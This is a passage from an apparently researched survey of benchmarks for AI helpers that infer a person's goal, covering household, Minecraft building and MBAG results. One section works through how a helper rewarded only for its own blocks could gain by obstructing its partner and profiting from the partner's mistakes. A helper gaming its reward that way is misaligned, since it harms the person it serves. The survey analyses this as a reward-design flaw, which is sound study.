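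In one episode, the person takes fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the countertop and asks for "that one on the table", which could mean a knife or a cooked burger. If she is bottling fruit, she needs the knife to slice it first. If she is packing a lunch, she needs to put fruit and a snack in a box, and the burger would count as the snack. But the program that controls her follows an efficient plan, so if she were packing a lunch, she would have put the fruit straight into the box. Putting it on the countertop suggests that she plans to slice it, so the helper should bring the knife.

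The program chooses what to ask for by weighing how much help it would bring against how long it takes to describe:

P(request) ∝ exp(3U − 1.5c),

where U is the average number of actions the request would save the person and c is the length of the description. The program may then leave out some of the words, on the assumption that the helper will reason about what she needs.

Wan and colleagues sort the episodes into four levels of difficulty. The examples below extend the fruit episode with a few invented objects.

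| Level | The request | What the helper needs to find the object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The knife on the table" | The words |
| 2 | "That one on the table" | The words and the goal, which rules out the burger |
| 3 | The same words, but there is also an empty jar on the table | The words, the goal and a judgement of which useful object she is more likely to want |
| 4 | "That", with a second knife in the sink | More information, for example from a question |

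If the knife would save her four actions and the jar three, and both take equally long to describe, then by the formula at level 3 she is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely to want the knife as the jar.

The person waits while the helper works, so the two have little to coordinate and the helper loses nothing by thinking first. A wrong guess also loses few points, because success earns 100, each action deducts one, and fetching an object usually takes four or five actions. The helper may try again under the rules, although Wan and colleagues allowed people and the hand-written helper only one attempt.

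### A shortcut in the second version

The first version had 10,000 episodes, and some were impossible to solve. For example, a helper might work out that someone packing a picnic still needs a drink, but have no way of telling whether she wants milk or juice. Version 2 has 116,146 episodes, which stop only at points where the person's earlier actions make the next request predictable. These are the success rates when the helper can see the whole home:

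| Helper in version 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 64% | 39% | 29% |
| Neural network | 30% | 29% | 13% | 15% |
| Neural network, told the goal | 26% | 35% | 24% | 24% |
| Neural network, told the relevant subgoal | 69% | 67% | 30% | 32% |

The hand-written rule looks for an object that fits the wording of the request and belongs to the same category as something the person has already handled, without inferring a goal. In version 1, it succeeded in 28% of level 2 episodes and 12% of level 3 episodes, while people succeeded in 80% and 36%. In version 2, it did almost as well as people on the two hardest levels. Wan and colleagues seem to have made the requests predictable, so that another object from the same category is a good guess.

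The rule would fail in the fruit episode, because a knife is not similar to an apple. But that episode can't occur in version 2, where goals involve only moving objects, not slicing, cleaning or heating them.

The neural network, which learned from expert demonstrations, fails 70% of the time even at level 1, where the request is unambiguous. Telling it the goal nearly doubles its success at level 3, so goal uncertainty matters, but most of its failures would remain. These results are weak evidence about large language models, which Wan and colleagues didn't test.

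At Level 3, the program assumes that the listener already knows the goal when it decides how much to leave unsaid, a flaw that affects people too. A real helper can only guess the goal, so some requests omit information it needs. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that, with so many possible goals, calculating what the helper could infer would take too much computation.

### Helping only with what the person can't do

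In Smart Help, the best help depends on the person's abilities as well as their goal. Suppose someone wants to cook a potato but can't open the microwave. Cao and colleagues argue that a helper should open the door and leave the rest to the person, because taking over the whole task can damage their self-esteem.

The main agent makes breakfast, makes coffee or tidies up. Six numbers describe how high it can reach, how much it can lift, and how well it can open, close, switch on and switch off objects. In the tests, exactly one of these abilities is at its lowest level. The helper receives a list of the objects and agents it can see, and is told whether the main agent's last action succeeded.

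The helper's reward penalizes unnecessary help. The helper earns 20 points for completing a step the main agent was working on, but loses 30 if the main agent could have done that step alone, for a net loss of 10. If p is the probability that the main agent can't do the step, helping earns an average of 20p − 10(1 − p), ignoring the small costs of acting and the penalty for an unfinished task. This is positive when p is above 1/3, so the helper should sometimes step in even when it thinks the main agent will probably manage alone. The 30-point penalty is based on an assumption about how people feel rather than a measurement, and a designer who valued independence more would get a helper that steps in less often.

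Cao and colleagues ran the same search algorithm with the true goal, an inferred goal and a random goal. The true and random goals are controls that show how much goal inference matters.

| Helper | Tasks completed | Helped when help was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the true goal | 59.3% | 67.8% |
| Search with an inferred goal | 17.8% | 32.8% |
| Search with a random goal | 4.3% | 1.5% |
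| GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 38.1% |
| Cao and colleagues' full method | 48.3% | 50.6% |

Using the inferred goal closes only about a quarter of the performance gap between using a random goal and using the true one, although the goal model's reported accuracy was 83.6%. In more than half of the recordings collected to train the model, the correct answer was either "wait" or "none" (meaning the main agent was out of sight), so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it recognises the steps that matter. Errors also accumulate from step to step, and making breakfast can involve seven steps in a row.

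A "goal" here is the main agent's current step, such as putting the potato in the microwave. The helper given the true goal therefore knows what the main agent is about to do, as in the original Watch-And-Help. There are only three tasks, so the helper has far less to infer about the overall goal than in Online Watch-And-Help.

The full method uses the same goal model as the search but does much better, possibly because it receives the model's internal features instead of a single best guess and can therefore take uncertainty into account. But the full method also learned how to help through practice, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two differences.

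Inferring disabilities had a smaller effect. When Cao and colleagues removed the information about abilities from a simpler version of their method, the share of completed tasks fell from 41.9% to 37.4%. The penalty for unnecessary help hardly changed the completion rate, but it raised "helping necessity", the share of the helper's work that the main agent couldn't have done, from 0.455 to 0.498. This measure needs some caution because its value for the full method is higher than the completion rate, which the published formula doesn't allow.

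The tests also leave out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the main agent could finish alone, so they never include a person who needs no help. A helper may still learn to hold back on individual steps.

### Physical limits and wanted objects in CHAIC

In CHAIC, the helper has to follow its partner and watch what the partner picks up or fails to pick up. It receives only images with depth information from its own position. The partner may be a child who can't reach high shelves, someone in a wheelchair, someone pushing a bicycle, or a frail person with a sixth of the normal strength. The partner can still succeed at an action beyond these limits, but the probability falls exponentially the further the action exceeds them.

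In a typical indoor task, the partner wants about ten objects, mostly of one kind, such as fruit. The pair has 3,000 frames to carry them to a goal location. Du and colleagues report three main measures:

- transport rate, the share of wanted objects that reach the goal location;
- efficiency improvement, the change in transport rate divided by the larger of the rates with and without the helper;
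- goal inference accuracy, the share of the objects delivered by the helper that the partner wanted.

For example, a helper that raises the transport rate from 53% to 77% has an efficiency improvement of 0.24/0.77, or 31%.

The table averages the published results over two groups of tasks. The last column leaves out moving house, where the partner wants all the furniture, so there is no goal to infer.

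| Helper | Transport rate: obstacles and moving house | Transport rate: other six tasks | Goal inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 39% | – |
| Random plans | 35% | 40% | 26% |
| Hand-written rules, any object | 55% | 49% | 25% |
| GPT-4o with images | 55% | 47% | 40% |
| GPT-4 with action recognition | 56% | 53% | 40% |
| Hand-written rules, told the goal | 68% | 67% | 89% |

Two tasks account for more than half of the improvement the rule-based helper makes when it doesn't know the goal. In one, obstacles block a partner in a wheelchair, who delivers only 7% of the objects alone. In the other, a frail partner has to load furniture onto a truck. A strong, mobile helper makes a big difference there even if it understands little about its partner, and even a helper following random plans nearly triples the transport rate.

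Knowing the goal matters more in the other six tasks, where the rule-based helper adds 10 percentage points without the goal and 27 with it. The goal probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the helper that knew it also received perfect object recognition and a record of the pair's progress. The rules are otherwise the same, so running them with the goal but ordinary object recognition would separate these effects.

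GPT-4 adds 13 points in these six tasks, only slightly more than the rules that choose objects at random. Differences within a single task are often too small to be informative, since the standard errors are 2 to 5 points. Du and colleagues attribute the weak goal inference to distance and obstructions, which often hide part of the partner's actions and lower the recognition model's accuracy below the 86% it reaches on prepared clips. They also report that the language model has difficulty balancing watching its partner with working independently.

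GPT-4o had the same difficulty more obviously. It often kept following its partner without working out what the partner wanted, and sometimes blocked the way. When the goal location was high up, the pair delivered 26% of the objects, while the partner alone delivered 28%. Du and colleagues ran these experiments in May and June 2024, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

In the shopping task, GPT-4 had a transport rate of 58%, the closest to the 61% achieved by the helper that knew the goal. GPT-4 was told in its prompt that the partner was collecting things of the same kind and that it should do likewise, so seeing the partner take one apple was almost enough to infer the goal. In one episode, GPT-4 first fetched a container because it would be useful whatever the partner wanted. It began collecting fruit, including grapes, only after the partner had picked up an apple.

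The rules behind the best results in the table don't take the partner's limits into account. They require the helper to find objects and containers, carry as much as possible and deliver everything before time runs out. CHAIC has no separate score for recognising what a partner can't do, so a helper can do well by knowing what the partner wants and being strong. A helper that took the high objects and left the low ones to a child might do better than these rules, but that would need a separate test.

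### The same household tasks with a shared goal

In C-WAH, Zhang and colleagues kept the simulator and the five household activities of Watch-And-Help but removed the demonstration. Both agents receive the goal, for example two plates on the dinner table, and have up to 250 steps to achieve it. Neither knows where everything is, and each sees only its own surroundings. They can message each other in ordinary language, but each message takes time away from the task.

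As in Overcooked-AI, both agents know the goal, so there is no distinction between helper and main agent. A wine glass could still belong on the table or in the dishwasher, but both agents know which. The difficulty is in searching the home and predicting the partner's next move.

An agent might usefully tell its partner that the plates are in the kitchen cabinet, or propose that one of them search the bedroom while the other searches the kitchen. CoELA, the agent that Zhang and colleagues built around a language model, first drafts the best message it could send, based on the goal, what it remembers of the home and the conversation so far. It then decides whether to send the message or do something else, such as fetch a plate.

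Zhang and colleagues compare CoELA with the planner from the original Watch-And-Help. With GPT-4, they report efficiency improvements of more than 40% across C-WAH and a second task in which agents transport objects. For C-WAH, this is the share of steps saved, so 40% corresponds to a speedup of 67%. Two agents that divided the work evenly would save 50%. The result is evidence that a language model can divide work and pass on useful information.

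If the goal were hidden from one of the agents, C-WAH would again test helping, but unlike in Watch-And-Help, the helper could ask about the goal. In the earlier example with two tables, correct help took 6 steps, wrong help 14 and watching first 8. If a question and its answer take one step in total, asking first takes 7. Asking is then better than guessing unless the helper is already more than (14 − 7)/(14 − 6) = 87.5% sure of its guess, so the helper would have to judge whether it was unsure enough to interrupt. HandMeThat's software already lets a helper ask the simulated person for clarification, but Wan and colleagues left this option out of their experiments because none of their models could ask questions.

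## Building from instructions in IGLU

In some Minecraft games, the main agent can state the goal in words and the helper can ask about it. The main agent, called the architect, sees the hidden goal, a target structure, and describes it in a chat. The helper, called the builder, places the blocks without seeing the target. IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) turned this game into competitions at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021 and 2022.

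### From recorded conversations to a competition

Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier introduced the game in 2019 and recorded people playing it. Their Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contains 509 conversations about 150 target structures. *MDC-R* (2025) explains that both players may write whatever they like, including questions. Architects sometimes correct the builder or themselves. According to *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (2022), the average structure has 23.5 blocks, but builders place or remove a block 49.5 times on average. A builder who finishes an average structure in that many actions places about 37 blocks and removes about 13 of them. Some removals correct mistakes, and others take away temporary supports for floating blocks.

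Researchers have since used the corpus to train AI builders. In the standard task, which *BAP v2* (2025) calls Builder Action Prediction, a model reads the conversation so far and predicts which blocks the human builder placed or removed next. The model acts only at moments when the human builder acted, so it never has to decide whether to build or ask. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation* (2024) has language models do this task by writing code, and merges everything both players wrote before an action into one instruction. If the human builder asked which colour to use, the model receives both the question and the answer, so it doesn't have to notice that the colour was missing.

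IGLU's other source was an assistant project at Facebook. *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) describes a bot that players could talk to in Minecraft. The bot had no fixed objective or reward, because the players were supposed to choose the tasks and judge the results. *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019) argues that the game's regularities make it easier to study how an assistant can learn from conversation. An open-ended assistant is closer to real help than a building exercise, but two such assistants are hard to compare without a common score. IGLU took its roles and scored targets from the corpus, and used CraftAssist's software to collect new data.

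### The building zone and the instructions

The building zone is 11 squares long, 11 wide and 9 high, and blocks come in six colours. In the 2022 version, the builder has 14 basic actions: do nothing, step in one of four directions, jump, place a block, break a block, or select one of the six colours. It can also turn its camera. During the test it receives the chat, a compass reading, its stock of blocks and a 64 × 64 pixel image of what is in front of it.

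Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *IDAT*, published the competition's data and tools. The first dataset consists of 127 completed games with 31 targets, in which architects wrote 811 instructions and builders asked 126 clarifying questions. Whole games were slow to collect, so the organisers gathered a second dataset of separate instructions:

1. A person receives a partly built structure from one of the earlier games.
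2. They build whatever they like for one minute.
3. They write an instruction that should allow someone else to make the same changes.
4. Another person reads the instruction and either carries it out or marks it as unclear and writes a question.

This produced 8,136 instructions, of which people marked 1,056 (13%) as unclear. Most of their questions were about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which existing blocks to change. The procedure doesn't include the first person answering these questions. The goal is also odd, since it is a record of something the first person has already built and doesn't need again.

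### How the score treats an ambiguous row

The main building score is F1, which combines the share of the required changes that the builder made with the share of its changes that were correct. If the target requires T changes, the builder makes M, and I of them match, then

F1 = 2I / (T + M).

A change is correct only if both its colour and its place match the target. If the target requires four changes and a builder makes four but gets only one right, it scores 2/8 = 0.25.

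The requirement to build in the right place is less strict than it sounds. *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022) calculates the training reward by sliding the structure horizontally across the zone, trying it in four rotations and using the best match. Mohanty and colleagues state that the competition's automatic scores don't account for shifts, but the algorithm in their appendix also searches for the best alignment before it calculates F1.

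For example, people marked the instruction "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally" as unclear. The row could run east from the highest block, or it could run north to south with any one of its four blocks directly east of the highest block. That gives five arrangements, assuming the row has to touch the highest block. The table gives each block's position as steps east and north of the highest block, and shows how each arrangement would score if the architect meant the row that runs east.

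| Arrangement | Positions | F1 with fixed positions | F1 after the best shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs east | (1,0) (2,0) (3,0) (4,0) | 1 | 1 |
| Runs north | (1,0) (1,1) (1,2) (1,3) | 0.25 | 1 |
| One block south, two north | (1,−1) (1,0) (1,1) (1,2) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Two blocks south, one north | (1,−2) (1,−1) (1,0) (1,1) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Runs south | (1,−3) (1,−2) (1,−1) (1,0) | 0.25 | 1 |

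The instruction doesn't give a colour either, so 5 × 6 = 30 structures fit it, even if all four blocks must be the same colour. The person who marked it as unclear asked only which colour to use, and an answer would have left five possible structures.

If the build is scored at its best shift and rotation, a builder that guesses the colour is right one time in six and scores 0.17 on average. Asking about the colour would raise this to 1. Asking about the direction wouldn't raise the score, because all five arrangements already count as correct. The final score compares only the builder's changes with the required ones, so the row doesn't have to be in the right place relative to the existing structure. The published algorithm doesn't specify whether it tries rotations as well as shifts. If it tries only shifts, a builder would still lose points for confusing east with north, but not for putting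 a row in the wrong part of the zone.

### What the builders achieved

In the 2021 competition, builders had to reproduce a structure from a finished human conversation and couldn't ask questions. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winner, with a completion score of 0.365, acted mostly at random, but extracted the colours mentioned in the chat and usually picked blocks in those colours. A trained agent that predicted the target from the text came second with 0.34. The 2021 metric used the best moment of each episode instead of its end, and the organisers later recognised that this favoured random behaviour. But the metric can't fully explain the result, because three judges who watched videos of both agents also preferred the winner, with an average vote of 0.88.

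The 2022 competition scored the structure at the end of the episode and added two tasks about clarifying questions. The table shows the best result for each task, taken from the competition retrospective by Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023). The baseline is the organisers' own entry.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build from an instruction | F1 | 0.150 | 0.254 |
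| Decide whether an instruction is clear | F1 | 0.732 | 0.766 |
| Choose a clarifying question | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.341 | 0.596 |

The best building score is about what a builder would get by placing four blocks and getting one right, even though the scoring is lenient about where a structure is built. Language is only part of the difficulty. *Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language* (2022) describes the baseline, which has two parts, either of which can fail. A language model turns the instruction into a list of blocks, and a separately trained policy walks around and places them one at a time, within 500 steps.

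Kiseleva and colleagues also trained a builder that received the target itself, which comes close to a known-goal control. It placed or removed a single block correctly in almost 90% of episodes, but completed the whole structure in only 25% of trials. Errors compound, so at 90% per block, the chance of completing 13 blocks without a mistake is only about 25%. The structures were randomly generated and the builder received exact positions instead of images, so the result can't be subtracted from the competition scores. It does show that a builder can receive the architect's exact target and still usually fail to complete it.

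The second-placed team replaced only the baseline's language model. Its translation of instructions into building commands improved from 0.3 to 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the correct commands, but F1 rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. The 0.95 is probably too high because the team's validation data included altered copies of training examples, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that language was no longer the main problem.

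Mohanty and colleagues then let people play the architect with the two best builders and the baseline. In each of 45 comparisons, a participant did the same task with two of the three and chose the better one. The competition winner won 17 of its 30 comparisons, the baseline 15 of 28, and the second-placed builder 13 of 32. Mohanty and colleagues see some agreement with the automatic scores, but it is weak, since 17 out of 30 is close to chance and the baseline beat the second-placed builder 9 to 6 despite a lower F1.

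None of the builders met people's expectations. They ignored commands, used the wrong colours or began acting at random after a few turns. One participant got the three blue blocks they had asked for, but the row went "the wrong way", though it might still have earned full marks on the automatic score.

### When to ask and what to ask

In the first question task, a model reads an instruction and predicts whether the person who received it marked it as unclear. The score is the average of the F1 scores for clear and unclear instructions. In the published test set, 1,129 of 1,293 instructions are clear, so a model that always answers "clear" is right 87% of the time but scores only 0.47. The best entry scored 0.766, only slightly above the baseline's 0.732.

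There may not have been much room for improvement. Three people who reassessed 100 of the instructions reached only "fair" agreement on the standard scale. Whether an instruction is unclear depends partly on who reads it, and no model can predict the reader's part from the text. Scoring a second person on the same test would show how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

In the second task, the model ranks a pool of questions that people wrote about unclear instructions. It earns 1 point if the annotator's question about the given instruction comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The winner averaged 0.596, a little better than if it had always ranked the right question second. Ranking is easier to score than free writing, but only one question counts as correct. For the row of four blocks, a model that ranked a question about the direction first would lose points because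 the annotator asked about the colour.

Neither task measures whether asking helps. A question is useful if its answer improves what the builder does. To measure this, a task would have to let the builder ask, receive an answer and then build, with a penalty for each question, as in the example with two tables. Under the forgiving score, such a builder would learn to ask about colour but hardly ever about direction, even though direction is among the things people asked about most.

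### Acting and asking in one episode

The organisers planned an "interactive builder" in 2021 but postponed it as too difficult. In 2022 they tested asking and building separately, and hoped that others would combine the winning entries. Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents*, worked on asking and building together in IGLU's world. Their system can detect that it needs more information and ask for help, and they report that several kinds of help from players improved its building. Combining the two skills is closer to what a helper needs than either of the question tasks.

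Mohanty and colleagues expected models such as GPT-4o and Gemini to narrow the gap, but tested neither, so we can learn little about current language models from the 2022 scores. More recent building projects with language models have mostly studied other questions. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) has several agents work together in Minecraft, with a prompt that states each agent's task. *MineCEraft* (2026) tests language models as construction engineers and explicitly forbids them to ask about dimensions, location or whether to build. When an instruction leaves out one of these details, the model has to guess, so the test can't show whether it would have noticed the missing detail.

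### Carrying out a request

IGLU meets the most basic condition for testing goal inference, because only the architect knows the target. The number of possible targets is enormous, and wrong blocks lower the score. But the builder learns about the goal almost entirely from the architect's words. In HandMeThat, the helper also had to use the person's earlier actions to work out what a request meant. An IGLU builder sees the existing blocks but never sees the architect do any of the work.

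The architect can't place blocks, so there is no baseline of the main agent working alone from which to calculate a speedup. The score measures how accurately the builder carries out a request. The builder doesn't have to decide which part of the job to leave to the architect, or avoid getting in the way.

The score even penalizes a builder for anticipating later instructions. Suppose the architect is describing a symmetrical house and asks for four blocks of the left wall. A builder that understood the plan might also add the four matching blocks on the right. If the target contains only the four requested blocks, the builder's F1 falls from 1 to 8/12 = 0.67, although the architect would have asked for the other four next. Such foresight could help in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, where the person builds too and gives no instructions.

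## Building an unseen house in the Minecraft Building Assistance Game

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), by Laidlaw and colleagues, the main agent is trying to build a particular house, which it sees as a transparent blueprint. The helper sees the blocks and the main agent's actions, but not the blueprint. Unlike in IGLU, both agents can build but they can't talk to each other, so the helper has to infer the design by watching the construction.

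### The grid, the houses and the reward

The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid in which each location holds one of ten block types, including air. At every step, an agent can do nothing, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one within reach. Blocks never run out, and an episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions, but only about 12,000 of these place or break blocks. The rest appear to be ways of giving a block to the other player, which matter only in another version of the game.

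The goals are houses that people built for the CraftAssist project, scaled down where necessary to fit into 9 × 8 × 8 blocks. The helper trains on some of the houses and is tested on others. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at about 10^400, but this presumably counts ways of filling the space with blocks, most of which look nothing like a house. The CraftAssist data contains more than 2,500 houses, according to Meta (2019). A goal drawn from 2,500 equally likely houses would have an entropy of about 11 bits, compared with about 1,300 bits for 10^400 equally likely goals. The helper's actual uncertainty is somewhere in between, because the test houses are new to it but still have floors, walls and roofs.

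Both agents receive the same reward, which is how much closer their actions bring the grid to the goal:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

Here s is the grid before the two actions, s′ is the grid after them and θ is the target house. The edit distance d is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the grid into the target. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward the agents for moving away from the goal, but its explanation makes the intended order clear. A correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

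The discount factor makes speed matter. Without discounting, a finished house would always earn the same total, no matter who built it or how many mistakes they corrected along the way. During training the discount factor is 0.95 per step, so a wrong block that someone removes 20 steps later loses 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64 points, and a correct block placed 100 steps from now is worth 0.006 points today. The helper therefore has little reason to spend time watching unless it can use what it learns fairly soon.

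### From foundations to decorations

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted goals that were numerous but structured, as people's goals usually are, and they wanted different kinds of help to require different amounts of knowledge about the goal. They also wanted a game that a university lab could afford to use for training. MBAG runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and can connect to the real game when a person wants to play.

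In one video on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the main agent outlines a foundation and the helper digs out the ground inside it. The helper only needs to know that the outline encloses a floor. In another, the main agent starts a roof, and the helper continues it while the main agent works on a different part of the house. This takes more knowledge, because the helper has to work out the roof's shape. Placing the final decorations takes the most knowledge, because the rest of the house may give no clue about where they belong.

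Giving players unlimited blocks serves the same aim. In the other version of MBAG, players collect blocks from one side of the grid and can give them to each other. A helper could then be useful just by fetching blocks, with almost no idea what the house should look like.

### A broken block as a correction

In a third video, the helper has built the stone walls one block too high. The main agent breaks one of the extra blocks, and the helper joins in to break the rest. Neither can say what is wrong, but the helper sees which player last changed each location, so it can tell that the main agent undid its work.

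Suppose that the helper is 80% sure the walls should be four blocks high and thinks they may be only three. Each block in the fourth row earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, so it builds the row. The main agent then breaks one of those blocks. To continue with invented numbers, suppose the chance of this is 20% if the walls should be three blocks high, and 2% (a slip) if they should be four. The helper's belief in three blocks rises to

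(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 71%.

Breaking another block in the fourth row now earns 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 points on average, so the helper breaks the rest of the row. If the main agent's error rate were higher, at 10%, the belief would rise only to 33%, and the helper would leave the other blocks alone. How useful a correction is therefore depends on how well the helper understands the main agent's mistakes.

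In the original Watch-And-Help, the helper kept putting a wine glass in the dishwasher because it never revised its goal. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the person could only add blocks, and the robot could finish the wrong shape before she could stop it. MBAG lets the main agent correct the helper at any point and gives the helper a reason to learn from the corrections.

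### How much helpers contribute

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested helpers with a simulated partner that imitates people. The partner learned from 18 recordings of five people, who built half of the houses alone and half with an experienced player who couldn't see the goal. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes with unfamiliar houses. The third column counts the blocks that the main agent placed or broke, but not its movements.

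| Helper | House completed | Main agent's actions | Share built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on which blocks to place | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

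An agent building alone from the blueprint completes 96% of a house in five minutes, while people complete 42%. The agent was trained for this task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This setup is close to a control with a known goal, except that the agent had no partner.

Without the blueprint, most of an untrained helper's actions are wrong. If it guesses among the nine solid block types at a location that needs a block, it is right 11% of the time and loses 0.78 points on average. A helper trained with PPO soon learns to build little or nothing, just as the helper in ColorGrid stopped collecting blocks when right ones were worth +1 and wrong ones −1. Laidlaw and colleagues also blame the shared reward, which depends on the main agent's actions as well as the helper's. But the helper built only 3.5% of the house even when its reward ignored the main agent's actions,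 so the hidden goal is probably the larger problem.

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search needs the outcome and reward of each action, but in MBAG both depend on the hidden house. AssistanceZero's network therefore uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs at each location and what the main agent will do next. It also suggests actions for the helper and estimates their long-term value. The search tries out sequences of these actions, draws the main agent's moves from the network's predictions, and counts each block at its expected reward, for example 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points for one that is 70% likely to be correct. The network then learns from the results of the search and from the true house, which the simulator reveals during training. Because the reward adds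 up block by block, the helper needs only one probability for each block type at each location, or 11,000 in total, rather than one for each of 10^400 houses.

AssistanceZero builds 27% of the house, but the completed share rises by only 9 percentage points, so the other 18 replace work that the main agent would otherwise have done. The main agent also makes 21% fewer changes. AssistanceZero did just as well when it followed the network's suggestions directly, without searching during the test, so extra computation at that point doesn't explain its lead over PPO.

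Two other experiments help explain the lead. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed AssistanceZero's memory, so that it saw only the current grid, its contribution fell from about 25% to roughly zero. This is good evidence that AssistanceZero learns about the house from the sequence of events, rather than just adding blocks that suit most houses. They also trained PPO to predict the house as an extra task, but the best version built only 2.8%. Predicting the goal doesn't seem to be enough unless the helper also uses the prediction to plan. The comparison slightly favours AssistanceZero, which trained for about 8.2 million steps while PPO trained for about 4.9 million.

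### Why the helper shouldn't be rewarded only for its own blocks

Two of the PPO helpers in the table earned points only for blocks they placed or broke themselves. This made learning easier but changed the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a helper may have an incentive to stop the main agent from building and do the work itself.

For example, suppose that a house needs ten more blocks and each agent can place one per step. The helper can work alongside the main agent, or it can stand in the way and place all ten blocks. With a discount factor of 0.95, its reward is:

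| What the helper does | Shared reward | Reward for its own blocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Works alongside the main agent | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Blocks the main agent and works alone | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The helper does better by cooperating under the shared reward, because the pair finishes in five steps instead of ten. If it were rewarded for its own blocks instead, it would do better by getting in the main agent's way. It would also benefit from the main agent's mistakes, because it would lose nothing when they happened and earn a point for fixing each one.

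There is no sign that the PPO helpers obstructed anyone. But a helper trained this way could build a large share of the house while making the main agent worse off, so its share is a poor measure of help unless it is reported alongside the main agent's result.

### A more capable simulated partner

After ten minutes of building alone, the imitation model has completed 41% of a house, compared with 80% for the people it imitates. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combined it with tree search, which steers it towards actions that are both humanlike and productive. The combined model completes 75% in ten minutes, but is slightly worse at predicting people's individual actions.

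The researchers trained a new AssistanceZero helper with this partner and compared it with two helpers that learn by imitation. The autocomplete helper, which doesn't see the blueprint, predicts the main agent's next action and acts when it is confident. The fine-tuned helper starts from the same model and then learns to copy the experienced player who helped in the recordings.

| Helper | House completed | Main agent's actions | Share built by the helper |
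|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The main agent here differs from the one in the first table, so the two sets of numbers can't be combined. Working alone, this agent takes 245 actions instead of 200 because it finishes more of the house. With AssistanceZero's help, it takes 27% fewer actions. Most of that help replaces work the main agent would have done itself, since it leaves little of the house unfinished when it works alone.

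The fine-tuned helper's weak result is limited evidence against imitation in general. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings, but had only nine recordings of a person helping.

The simulated partner used in training also affects what a helper learns. Helpers did worst when they had trained with partners that build nearly optimally, much as in Overcooked-AI. The partner in the second table is more humanlike, but it chooses actions with a search in which the helper does nothing. It can respond to blocks the helper has already placed, but it doesn't plan to leave part of the house to the helper or choose actions to make the design clearer.

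### What the score leaves out

Laidlaw and colleagues report the helper's total share of the house without breaking it down by type of help. Every block counts equally, so that share could consist mostly of work that needs little knowledge of the design. For example, a 180-block house might have 49 floor blocks, three rows of wall with 24 blocks each, 49 roof blocks and 10 decorations. A helper that waits for the main agent to lay the first row of the walls and then copies it twice places 48 blocks, or 27% of the house. The decorations make up only 6%. Separate scores for foundations, walls, roofs and decorations would show whether the helper can also help with the parts that need detailed knowledge of the design.

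The goal also never changes, and the main agent always knows it exactly. The main agent may break a block because the block is wrong, by mistake, or to clear space for something else, but never because it has changed its mind about the design. People who build without a blueprint often decide what they want as they go along, and a helper trained in MBAG gets no practice with that.

The helper can't speak, so it can't ask whether the walls should be three or four blocks high. It can find out by building a fourth row and seeing whether the main agent removes it, but this takes longer than asking.

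### Later use in BlockAssist

Each episode of MBAG has a new house, and the helper carries over nothing it has learned about a particular player. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the theory of repeated assistance games, in which the same pair interacts many times. It gives efficient learning algorithms for both players. When the players use them, their long-run reward approaches at least 63% of what the best pair of policies would earn. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

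BlockAssist applied MBAG to repeated play with real people. Gensyn, a company developing a network for decentralised machine learning, released it as a public demonstration. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* says it follows the AssistanceZero setup, in which only the player knows the goal. One player's uploaded model, maconyskill's *blockassist*, loads MBAG's code. After each session, BlockAssist retrains the helper on a recording of the player, so in principle it could learn one person's building habits. Gensyn's announcement gives no measurements of whether the helper became more useful, and the company no longer actively maintains BlockAssist, according to its *BlockAssist (Paused)*.

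## Physical care by simulated robots in Assistive Gym

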